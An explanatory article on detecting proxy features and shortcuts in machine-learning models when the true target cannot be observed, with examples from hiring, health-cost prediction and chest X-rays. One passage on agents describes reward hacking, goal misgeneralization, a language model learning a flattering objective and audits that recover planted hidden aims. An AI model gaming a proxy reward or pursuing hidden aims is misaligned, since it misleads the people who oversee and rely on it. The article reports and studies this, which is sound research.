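# Detecting proxy features a model relies on when the true target is unobservable

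## The target, the label and the features a model uses

A screening model is a computer program that scores people, images or texts to help decide which should get further attention. A firm might use one to choose whom to interview, or a hospital to choose which patients to offer extra care. Developers usually build such a model with machine learning. They collect past cases, attach a recorded outcome to each, and adjust the program until its scores match those outcomes. Often, though, nobody can record the outcome people care about, such as how well an applicant would do the job, so developers train the model on a stand-in. The model can then match the stand-in closely by relying on something that is only correlated with good job performance, and the usual accuracy figures will still look good. Detecting proxy features means finding out whether a model does this without a record of the true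 outcome to check it against.

Hiring is an everyday example. Only one job application in 20 leads to an interview, according to The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026), and AI filters turn away the vast majority. *Biased Algorithms are Deciding Who Gets Hired*, a commentary by McCormack and Schwarz for the New York Civil Liberties Union, describes a hiring system that looked for traits linked to success on the job. The two strongest indicators were being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse. Presumably the Jareds in the firm's records had done well, but nobody thinks their name was the reason.

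### The notation and the two gaps

X is all the information the model has about a case, and f(X) is the score it computes from X. The target, Y*, is what the people using the model care about but cannot record directly. The label, Y, is the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict instead. This notation comes from *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which gives three pairs of target and label: job performance and supervisors' reviews, creditworthiness and loan default, and medical need and the cost of care. A well-known health-care algorithm used the last pair. A proxy feature, P, is a property of the input, such as the name Jared, that correlates with the target or the label in the data but is not what the task is about.

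Y* cannot be recorded directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) starts with height, which can be measured. Each ruler reading equals a person's true height plus some error, and if the errors are unbiased, the average of many readings approaches the true height. Socioeconomic status cannot be measured this way, so researchers infer it from income, education, occupation and similar variables. Measuring income repeatedly will not show whether income was the right thing to measure. Height data can also be biased. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so averaging the entries would leave an error that differs by sex. A supervisor's review of an employee is probably more like these self-reported heights than like ruler readings.

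One gap is that the label may differ from the target. Guerdan and colleagues trace it to a step they call measurement, in which developers choose a recorded quantity to stand for Y*. In the next step, prediction, the model learns a map from X to that quantity. Developers can check the prediction step on held-out cases, which were not used in training, but this does not check the measurement step because Y* is unobserved in those cases too. A high score on held-out data therefore shows that f(X) predicts Y, and concluding that it also predicts Y* requires assumptions. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from earlier work on child welfare in which developers imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and list the worries that remain. For example, if a supervisor gives lower reviews to people who leave at five o'clock, a model that predicts the reviews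 perfectly will give those people lower scores too.

The other gap arises when the model predicts Y through the wrong features, which can happen even when every label is correct. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) cites a set of chest X-rays in which many of the patients with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, already had a thin drain in the chest to treat it. These patients are labelled correctly, but a classifier can score well by finding the drain. It will then do worse on patients who have not yet been treated, who are the people a screening model is for. The Oracle Test does not cover this problem because it assumes perfect prediction everywhere.

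It can be hard to tell from outside whether the label or the feature is at fault. If managers at the lacrosse firm gave better reviews to men from a certain kind of school, then "Jared" correctly predicted the label, and the label was at fault. If a few Jareds happened to be good at their jobs, the reviews may have been fair and the feature an accident of a small sample. The remedy is better reviews in the first case and more varied data in the second.

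### A hundred old cases and forty new ones

An invented example makes the second gap precise. A heating firm is hiring repair technicians. Its application form describes a broken boiler, asks what is wrong with it, and asks about the applicant's education. The intended rule is to interview applicants who diagnose the fault correctly. A rival rule is to interview applicants who attended Northgate College. The firm has records of 100 past applicants. It took on all of them for a trial period and noted whether each turned out to be a good technician. We assume for now that these notes are accurate.

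All 50 applicants who got the boiler right happened to have been to Northgate, and none of the 50 who got it wrong had. The first group turned out to be good technicians and the second did not. Then 40 new applications arrived from another region, where the applicants who got the boiler right had not been to Northgate and those who got it wrong had.

| Applicant | Past cases | New cases | Intended rule | Northgate rule |
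|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, Northgate | 50 | 0 | interview | interview |
| Wrong diagnosis, no Northgate | 50 | 0 | reject | reject |
| Right diagnosis, no Northgate | 0 | 20 | interview | reject |
| Wrong diagnosis, Northgate | 0 | 20 | reject | interview |

Both rules score 100% on the past cases but disagree on every new one. There are only two possible answers, so exactly one rule is right in each new case. If good technicians are still the ones who can diagnose a boiler, the intended rule scores 100% again and the Northgate rule scores 0%. The Northgate rule is a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that relies on a proxy feature, works on the available data, and fails when the feature no longer matches the target.

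Real data are seldom this clean, which usually makes the shortcut harder to detect. Across all 140 cases, the Northgate rule gets 100 right, or 71%, which is low enough for someone to investigate. If only 2% of cases had gone against the pattern, the rule would have scored 98% and probably been put into use. When the intended rule is always right, the shortcut's accuracy is one minus the share of cases on which the two rules disagree.

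The 100 past cases are ambiguous data, because the intended rule and the shortcut give the same answer on them. The 40 new cases are disambiguating data, because the answers differ. How much someone can learn about a model from its behaviour depends on which kind of data they have, and on whether the disambiguating cases have trustworthy labels.

**Labelled disambiguating data.** When labelled examples separate the target from the proxy, accuracy on them shows which one a model relies on, and very few are needed. Lee and colleagues use the example of a classifier for cows and camels whose training photographs show every cow on grass and every camel on sand. Sorting by animal and sorting by background both work perfectly on those photographs, but the label of a single picture of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between them. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs.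 Each output must fit the labelled data, and the outputs' predictions on new, unlabelled data must be close to statistically independent of one another. Requiring only disagreement would be too weak, since a rule and its exact opposite disagree everywhere and rely on the same features. The method then selects the new cases on which the outputs differ most, and a person labels those. In experiments where the label and the misleading feature were perfectly correlated in the training data, Lee and colleagues found that DivDis with four such labels beat two standard retraining methods that used 128.

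With **unlabelled disambiguating data**, the firm has the 40 new applications but nobody to label them. It can still run both rules and find that they give different results on all 40, so it knows that the choice of rule matters and which applicants it affects, but not which rule is right. If the firm has only one trained model, it learns somewhat less. It can notice that none of the applicants the model rejects went to Northgate, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that the model is wrong.

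When all the available data are ambiguous, behaviour cannot show which rule a model uses, however many cases are tested. A thousand more applicants like the first hundred would leave both rules at 100% accuracy. Lee and colleagues define a set of near-optimal functions, F^ε = {f ∈ F : L_p(f) ≤ ε}. It contains every function in F, the functions a training method could produce, whose expected error L on data of kind p is at most some small ε. Any two members of this set give nearly identical answers on data of kind p, so no held-out sample of that data can separate them. Both of the heating firm's rules belong to the set even at ε = 0. Researchers have also formally studied the limiting case, telling apart two classifiers whose outputs are identical.

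This also happens outside toy examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows that ordinary training procedures can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data but can behave very differently in use. Its examples include computer vision, medical imaging and the prediction of clinical risk from health records.

When the target is unobservable, the firm is in the unlabelled situation at best, and often in the ambiguous one. A person can see that a photograph taken in a desert shows a cow, but can't tell from an application form whether the applicant is a good technician. The firm may be able to find applicants who break the Northgate pattern, but it cannot label them with Y*.

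The firm can attach Y to the new data, but the two gaps then interact. The firm's notes may be inaccurate. If the supervisor who writes them went to Northgate and thinks well of its graduates regardless of how they work on boilers, the notes on the 40 new people would follow the college. The shortcut would then score 100% against those notes and the intended rule 0%. The firm would have labelled disambiguating data and an unequivocal result, but the result would favour the wrong rule.

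There may not even be notes, because a decision can determine whether anyone observes the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues describe this problem, which is called selective labels. For instance, a court sees whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if it granted bail. If the heating firm adopts the Northgate rule, it will never hire the 20 people who could diagnose the boiler but had not been to the college, so it will never have the records that would have exposed the shortcut.

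### Looking past the score

When accuracy cannot distinguish between two rules, investigators can change the model's input and observe its output, or they can examine the model's internals. Both approaches require some vocabulary.

A neural network turns its input into a score through a series of layers, and the numbers that each layer computes are its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on those activations to read off some feature, for instance whether the applicant went to Northgate. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, since they take readings without changing the model. A probe tests whether information about some factor is present in that part of the model. That information may be present even if training did not put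 it there. On a standard task of recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained network with random settings reduced a probe's error from 8% to 2%.

So a feature can be present in the activations without affecting the output. Two things correlate when they tend to occur together, whereas A depends causally on B when changing B, with all else held fixed, changes A. Among the 100 past applicants, the intended rule's decisions correlate perfectly with attendance at Northgate. But removing the college from a form doesn't change the intended rule's decision, while it flips the shortcut's. A model encodes a feature when its activations contain information about it. It relies on the feature when its output depends causally on it, and this reliance is how a proxy feature does harm.

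Many results in this field are given as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) explained it to radiologists as the probability that a diseased patient is rated with more suspicion than a healthy one. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) derives the formula ∫ f_p(x) F_n(x) dx, which multiplies the likelihood of each score x among positive cases by the share of negative cases that score below x, then adds up the results. Both of the heating firm's rules have an AUROC of 1 on the old cases. On the new ones, with accurate notes, their AUROCs are 1 and 0. An AUROC is always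 calculated against a particular label, so any flaw in that label carries over to the AUROC.

### From classifiers to agents

The models discussed so far give one answer per case, but both gaps also appear in agents, which take a series of actions. Developers often train an agent with a reward, a number that rises when it does what they want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates goal misspecification, where the developers specify the wrong goal, from goal misgeneralization, where the agent learns a goal that looks right in training but turns out wrong in use. Misspecification can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent does well by a proxy reward and poorly by the true reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) writes these rewards as r̂ and r*, which correspond to Y and Y*. Misgeneralization resembles the earlier example of a model that relied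 on a chest drain to detect a collapsed lung.

The same two kinds of data also exist for game-playing agents. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests agents on "distinguishing" levels, where the intended goal and a proxy goal call for different behaviour, and on "non-distinguishing" levels, where both call for the same behaviour. On distinguishing levels, agents that did badly on the intended goal still did well on the proxy goal, which the researchers had never used in training.

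Early signs suggest that researchers can find unintended objectives without being told what they are. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) examined a language model trained on a reward for helpfulness, which can also encourage flattery, and its method found a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 trials. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) recovered hidden aims from models' activations, including promoting a made-up dessert brand, but the researchers had planted those aims themselves. An investigator can cross out a college on an application form, but an unintended objective may appear only in the pattern of many choices across many situations. Whether tests built for classifiers can find one there is an open question.

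## When the label is itself a proxy

Suppose a clinic can afford extra care for its sickest patients and trains a model to find them. The clinic has no record of how much care each patient needs, so it uses the cost of each patient's care as the label. It serves two equally ill groups of 100 patients, with ten patients in each group at every level of need from 1 to 10. Patients in group A get all the care they need, which costs $1,000 per level. Patients in group B live further away and get only 70% of the care they need, so their care costs $700 per level.

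The model predicts every patient's cost to the dollar, and the clinic offers extra care to everyone whose predicted cost is above $7,000. That includes the 30 patients in group A at levels 8, 9 and 10 but nobody in group B, where even the sickest patients cost exactly $7,000. If the clinic had filled the same 30 places by need, it would have taken all 20 patients at level 10 and ten of the 20 at level 9, and about half of the 30 would have come from group B.

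The usual checks find nothing wrong, because the model predicts cost without error in both groups. It is therefore perfectly calibrated for cost, meaning that patients with the same score have the same cost whichever group they belong to. But a score of $7,000 means a need of 7 in group A and a need of 10 in group B. Even someone who knew every patient's need could miss this difference if they looked at only one summary figure. If a need of 8 or more counts as high, the model's scores have an AUROC of 0.96 against true need, because most high-need patients still score higher than most other patients.

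More data would not help, because many joint distributions of (X, Y, Y*) share the same distribution of (X, Y), and a larger sample only estimates that shared distribution more precisely. Suppose that at another clinic everyone has full access and group B really is 30% less ill. Its records of care and cost could be identical to the original clinic's, yet the model would be right to leave group B out there. Any statistic an auditor computes from X and Y would be the same at both clinics, so it can't show which clinic the auditor is looking at. Testing the assumptions behind what Guerdan and colleagues call the measurement step therefore requires information other than X and Y.

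### Validity as a list of checks

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe, and Jacobs and Wallach borrow their vocabulary. A construct is an abstraction such as medical need or teacher effectiveness. Its operationalization is the choice of measurable quantities to represent it and the rule connecting them to it. Construct validity is the extent to which the resulting measurements are meaningful and useful measures of the construct. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of validity, plus reliability, which is whether repeated measurements agree. An auditor can turn each of these into a task. Several of the cases below come from value-added models, which rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores.

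| Property | What an auditor can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Measure again when nothing relevant has changed | A respected New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Face validity | Read some scores and look for implausible ones | Very ill patients usually do cost more, so cost passes |
| Content validity | List what the construct includes and compare it with what the label records | Arrests miss crimes that led to no arrest and include false arrests |
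| Convergent validity | Compare the scores with a well-validated measure of the same construct | A teacher with excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and parents got a low score |
| Discriminant validity | Look for correlations with other constructs that are stronger or weaker than expected | A measure of socioeconomic status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
| Predictive validity | See whether the scores predict related facts that the model left out | Patients with equal predicted costs should be about equally ill |
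| Hypothesis validity | See whether the scores reproduce well-supported findings | People with lower socioeconomic status should have worse health |
| Consequential validity | Follow what happens once people act on the scores | Teachers began to teach to the test |

Reliability is probably the easiest of these to check and the least informative about a cost label, because a bill shows the same number every time someone reads it. Most of the other checks need facts from outside the model's own data.

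*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns one row of the table into a statistical test that does not require Y*. The auditor names one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable stand-ins for the target, and an impermissible one, such as race. The auditor then rescales the model's scores separately to predict each outcome and tests whether the prediction errors are larger for the impermissible one. The model passes if they are. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the model may be flawed or the sample may be too small.

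Coston tried this on a model that predicts first-year law school grades from admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The model passed for gender but not for race. Guessing "white" every time would be right for 93% of the people in the data, which may explain part of the failure on race. The invented clinic's model would pass easily, because it predicts cost exactly and group membership only roughly. The test can catch a model that has become a detector of race or gender, but not a bad label that the model predicts well.

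### The health-cost study

The invented clinic is a simplified version of a real case. By industry estimates, commercial tools that predict health risk are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used. They had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, as well as the patients' later outcomes, which outside auditors rarely get. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, without race, to predict the next year's total medical costs. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and asked doctors to consider the programme for those above the 55th.

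The algorithm predicted its label, cost, well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, care for Black patients cost an average of $5,147 the following year, compared with $4,995 for White patients, and the averages were also close in the top 5% of scores. Counting patients by race would not have revealed a problem either, because Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off.

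The problem appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues linked the scores to health records, which contained diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, so an accurate prediction of their costs understated their need. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, and distrust of the health system.

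To see how much this mattered, they ran a simulation that repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of those identified for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This rise does not show what retraining the algorithm would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illness, which a model has to predict.

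Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models, using the same method with three different labels, and looked at who scored above the 97th percentile in held-out data. Black patients made up 14.1% of that group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Changing only the label therefore nearly doubled the Black share. The model trained on chronic conditions was moderately worse at predicting cost. Its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the top group of the model trained on total cost.

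The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Switching to a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, with the same inputs and training process, cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Human review had corrected much less. Of the patients doctors actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

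The programme is meant for the people who will benefit most, and health systems assume that these are the people with the greatest needs. Even a perfect measure of illness would not show whether that assumption is right. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* that construct validity does not settle whether the construct was the right target.

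### Five sources of target variable bias

Unequal access is one of several reasons why a label can differ from its target. Guerdan and colleagues use the term target variable bias for the whole family and trace its sources on a causal diagram, where an arrow from A to B means that A affects B. Besides X, Y and Y*, the diagram contains D, the decision, and Z, information that people can see but the model can't, such as what a social worker hears on the phone. Its main arrows are:

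X → D, Z → D, D → Y*, D → Y, Y* → Y

X and Z are also connected to Y* and Y, and the direction depends on the case. For example, a risk factor in someone's records may lead to a disease, or the disease may have produced the records.

Outcome measurement error concerns the arrow from Y* to Y. Examples include the health-cost label and a manager's biased review of an employee. This error can occur even when the decision does not affect the outcome, as when people rate comments for toxicity. The other four sources arise only when the decision affects the outcome, and a better measure of the outcome would not remove them.

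Intervention effects arise because past decisions changed the outcomes a model learns from. Suppose a school wants to predict which pupils will fail without tutoring. In earlier years it tutored its weakest pupils, and many of them passed. A model trained on those records learns that such pupils often pass and scores similar pupils as low risk, so the school is less likely to give them the tutoring that helped the earlier pupils. Obermeyer and colleagues had to rule out a large effect of this kind, since the extra-care programme might have improved the health of patients with high scores.

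Selective labels, as in the earlier bail and heating-firm examples, also affect child welfare screening. An agency sees some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only in the cases it chose to investigate. Selection bias makes this worse, because those cases are not a random sample. For instance, models that predict re-arrest perform worse for groups that courts have denied bail more often.

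Confounding occurs when something in Z influences both the decision and the outcome. A doctor might admit a patient after seeing a worrying heart trace that is missing from the model's data. Patients with such traces are more likely to be admitted and more likely to die, so the model may learn that admission is dangerous.

### Choosing among candidate labels

When an organisation has recorded several possible labels, Guerdan and colleagues suggest outcome cross-validation, which means training a model on one label and testing how well it predicts the others. This would have given little warning in the health-cost study, because all three new models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, even though the groups they selected differed greatly in racial make-up. Auditors therefore have to compare results across groups of patients as well as across labels.

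*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a method that does this with a small sample. The idea is that if a label means the same thing for Black and White patients, the patients it marks as high risk should look similar in both groups. AEquity measures similarity by how hard the data are to learn. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and tries to reconstruct it, on increasing numbers of records from one group. The curvature of the resulting error curve gives an estimate of how many records the network needs, and the base-2 logarithm of that estimate is the AEq value. The auditor calculates this value for each group under each candidate label and prefers the label with the smallest difference between groups.

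Gulamali and colleagues tested this on the three labels from the health-cost study, using a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, or 3% of the data. Among high-risk patients, the AEq values for Black and White patients differed by 0.47 when the label was total cost. On a base-2 scale, one group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. When the label was chronic conditions, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). Among low-risk patients, differences remained under every label but were smallest for chronic conditions.

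The method also helped choose a label for predicting deaths in a national health survey. With samples of 400 people, the difference between Black and White participants was 1.00 for death within one year and 0.60 for death within five, which favoured the five-year label. On chest X-rays, Gulamali and colleagues used AEquity to decide which patients to collect more data from, and the gap in AUROC between Black and White patients shrank by between 29% and 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. They could not test label choice on the X-rays because that dataset had no better labels to compare with.

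AEquity requires few enough resources to run before anyone builds a full model. However, it compares groups with each other, not labels with the target. It could therefore miss a label that is equally misleading for both groups, or flag a good label because the groups tend to have different illnesses. In the health-cost data, its result matched a conclusion that Obermeyer and colleagues had already drawn from medical measurements, which is encouraging but only one case. Gulamali and colleagues also acknowledge that the method cannot establish why a label is distorted, and that fixing the distortion may require new labels that are expensive to collect.

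### A second measure is also a proxy

A sceptic could say that counting chronic conditions just swaps one proxy for another. A doctor has to see a patient to diagnose anything, so people with poor access to care may have fewer recorded conditions as well as lower costs. Adebamowo and colleagues warn that a label in health data may reflect undertesting rather than disease. The sceptic could also object that if every measure has to be checked against another, the checking never ends.

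If Black patients in the health-cost study had less access to diagnosis, their records undercounted their conditions. The records still showed more conditions for them than for White patients with the same score, so the true gap was probably larger. An auditor who knows the direction of an error can often use a measure without knowing the error's size. The laboratory results have different weaknesses. A blood sugar reading exists only if someone ordered the test, but it does not depend on what the hospital charged. To dismiss the finding, a sceptic would have to explain why diagnoses, blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function all exaggerate Black patients' illness at equal scores.

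*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) builds on older results showing that three imperfect measures can be used to estimate one another's error rates. Suppose that each patient either has a high need or does not, and that we have three yes-or-no measures of that need. There are eight possible patterns of answers, whose frequencies sum to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. The unknowns also number seven, namely the share of patients with high need and each measure's true and false positive rates. Two measures would supply only three numbers for five unknowns.

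The key assumption is that, among patients with the same true need, the measures' errors are independent. The covariance of measures i and j, which reflects how much they agree beyond chance, is then

Cov(Mᵢ, Mⱼ) = π(1 − π)dᵢdⱼ

where π is the share of patients with high need and d is a measure's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. Dividing Cov(M₁, M₂) by Cov(M₂, M₃) leaves d₁/d₃, so an auditor can learn which measure tracks need more closely without ever observing need. The auditor must also assume that at least one measure says "yes" more often when need is high, since otherwise "high" and "low" could be swapped. A fourth measure would supply 15 numbers for nine unknowns, and the surplus makes it possible to test the independence assumption.

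That assumption often fails. Jacobs and Wallach note that scores from a tool that predicts re-arrest would probably agree with scores from other tools based on arrests, which would give a false sense of security. Cost, number of appointments and number of diagnoses all depend on access to care, so their agreement could partly reflect access. Egami and Shin relax the assumption by allowing shared errors if recorded features, such as the difficulty of a text, account for them. The method still fails if the errors have an unrecorded common cause or if someone can manipulate all the measurements at once. In a related approach, *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) corrects a biased measurement using other variables that the source of the bias does not affect.

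The same problem arises when people rate the quality of an answer. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each rating as the result of both the answer's quality and cognitive, contextual and social influences on the rater. If three raters all prefer long answers, their agreement will make length look like part of quality, and hiring 30 more raters with the same preference won't help. A rater who checks the facts without seeing the full answer would add more information, because that person's mistakes would have different causes.

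When a label is a proxy, the true target can sometimes still be measured. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates targets that are fundamentally unobservable, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that someone could measure but hasn't, such as a detailed assessment of health needs. A hospital could pay doctors to assess a random sample of patients thoroughly and use the results to correct its cheaper measures, but a court has no similar way to measure crimes that nobody detected.

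## What a shortcut is and why models learn one

Even when every label is right, a model can predict the labels in the wrong way, as the Northgate rule did. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance when the positions changed. It had learned to classify the shapes by their position, whereas people would classify them by their appearance. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller.

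Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision.

### Overfitting, noise and biased labels

Several other faults can make a model unreliable, and they affect its accuracy in different ways. In the heating firm example, skill and attendance at Northgate College matched perfectly among the 100 past applicants but not among the 40 new ones. The table shows the accuracy that each fault would produce, measured against the firm's own notes.

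| Fault | Past applicants | More applicants like them | The 40 new applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting: the model has memorised names | 100% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Noise: the model uses the intended rule, but a tenth of the notes are wrong at random | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Biased label: the notes favour Northgate and so does the model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shortcut: the notes are accurate but the model goes by Northgate | 100% | 100% | 0% |

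An ordinary held-out test exposes overfitting, and more data usually reduces it and helps a model average out random label errors. Neither the test nor more data fixes a shortcut, and Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts a model could learn. The biased label never lowers accuracy measured against that label, so finding the bias takes a second measure of the target, as in the health-cost study.

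### What makes a correlation spurious

Calling a feature a shortcut assumes there is a rule we want the model to learn, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that this is "in the eye of the beholder". Data can show how often a feature accompanies a label, but not why, or what people want to use the model for.

A chest drain is, in a sense, causally linked to a collapsed lung, because the collapse is why a doctor put the drain in. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) instead describes the drain as a product of the health-care process with no causal link to the diagnosis. The collapse also produces the visible edge of the lung that radiologists look for, and nobody calls that spurious. Unlike the edge, the drain appears only after the diagnosis, so it is useless for screening. A hospital counting its past cases could reasonably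 use the drain as evidence, even though the images and labels might be identical in both projects.

A hospital tag is less clearly a shortcut, because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals and a doctor who ignored them would make worse predictions. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested models on 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the model could identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combine this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Suppose that 40 of 100 scans from one hospital show pneumonia and 5 of 100 from another. A model that uses only the tag has an AUROC of 0.75 on the pooled scans. Within either hospital its AUROC is 0.5, because every patient there has the same tag, so it can't help a doctor decide which of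 them to treat.

A patient's age is a still harder case. DeGrave, whose work on COVID-19 appears below, told the University of Washington's Allen School that inferring COVID-19 partly from old age is "not wrong per se", though a doctor would expect an X-ray result to reflect signs of disease in the image. A doctor who then adjusted the result for age would count age twice.

Even a real biological correlation can be unsafe to rely on. ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology* covers a study of more than 8,000 patient samples. A model meant to detect mutations in the BRAF gene might learn that they often occur alongside another feature of tumours, microsatellite instability, and predict the mutation from that instead. Its predictions then hold only where the two occur together. Whether that matters depends on which patients the model will be used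 on, and the training data don't show who they will be.

### Predictivity and availability

In the star and moon pictures, shape and position predicted the label equally well, so accuracy alone can't explain why the network used position. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. To vary the two independently, they built artificial datasets in which every case has only two underlying features, a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s.

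Each case belongs to a class y, which is +1 or −1. Each feature is a random number from a bell curve centred on yμ, so its sign usually matches the class, and its predictivity ρ is the chance that it does. The core feature had ρ = 0.9, which requires a μ of about 1.28. The shortcut feature was at most as predictive, and within each class the two features had a correlation of 0.6. The model never receives these two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

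x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions and each α sets how strongly a feature is written into the input. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available without making it any more predictive.

Some use of the shortcut is sensible here, because two imperfect clues are better than one. If the shortcut's ρ is 0.85, the best possible classifier still gives it about 40% of the weight it gives the core feature. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as an excess:

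bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

The measure of reliance compares how closely a classifier's decisions follow the sign of the shortcut, z_s, with how closely they follow the sign of the core feature, z_c, across a grid of 900 combinations of the two. A classifier that used only the shortcut would score +1, and one that used only the core feature would score −1.

When the two features were equally predictive, the trained networks relied more on the more available one. If the shortcut was sufficiently more available, they relied more on it even when it was the worse predictor. In one example, this bias toward the shortcut reached 0.53. Adding layers increased the bias. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias.

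Hermann and colleagues also used several approximations to derive a rule for very wide two-layer networks. Availability makes no difference in a linear network, but in a network of ReLUs (common units that replace negative numbers with zero), the feature with the larger product αμ has more influence on the output. So a feature that is right 70% of the time (μ ≈ 0.52) outweighs one that is right 90% of the time once it is about two and a half times as available.

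Hermann and colleagues found similar effects in images. ResNet-18, a standard image network, classified pictures of a circle and a square by the larger shape, even when the smaller one predicted the label better. With photographs of birds, it relied on the background more than the background's predictivity justified. When they removed patches or colour from the background, the network did better on birds in unusual surroundings. A chest drain is probably a highly available feature in this sense, because it is a solid tube, whereas the edge of a collapsed lung can be a faint line.

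### Testing COVID-19 models at other hospitals

The classic way to look for a shortcut is to test a model on data in which the proxy no longer predicts the target. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, did this with models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many published models had learned from positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources, however trivial, matched the label perfectly.

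DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. They built another from 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images, all from one region of Spain, and expected it to have fewer problems. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, gives the resulting AUROCs:

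| Training data | Held-out images from the same dataset | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed sources | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| One Spanish region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing scores 0.5, so the fall from 0.992 to 0.76 removes about half of the model's gain over guessing. Drawing both classes from one region did not help.

A drop like this can have causes other than a shortcut. The images from scientific papers might show more obvious disease, for example, while many of the Spanish patients had tested positive without visible signs. DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19, but the drop remained. It also remained with every other network design they tried, and with a logistic regression on features from a network pretrained on everyday photographs. Hermann and colleagues found linear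 models relatively unbiased, but in their experiments the core feature was at least as predictive as the shortcut. In the COVID-19 data, the source of an image predicted the label perfectly, so even an unbiased classifier could be expected to use it.

Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score, highlighted the image edges, the patient's shoulders and the small markers that show left and right. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's estimated probability for the negative image rose from about one in a million to almost one in two. Swapping random patches of the same size usually changed the estimate far less.

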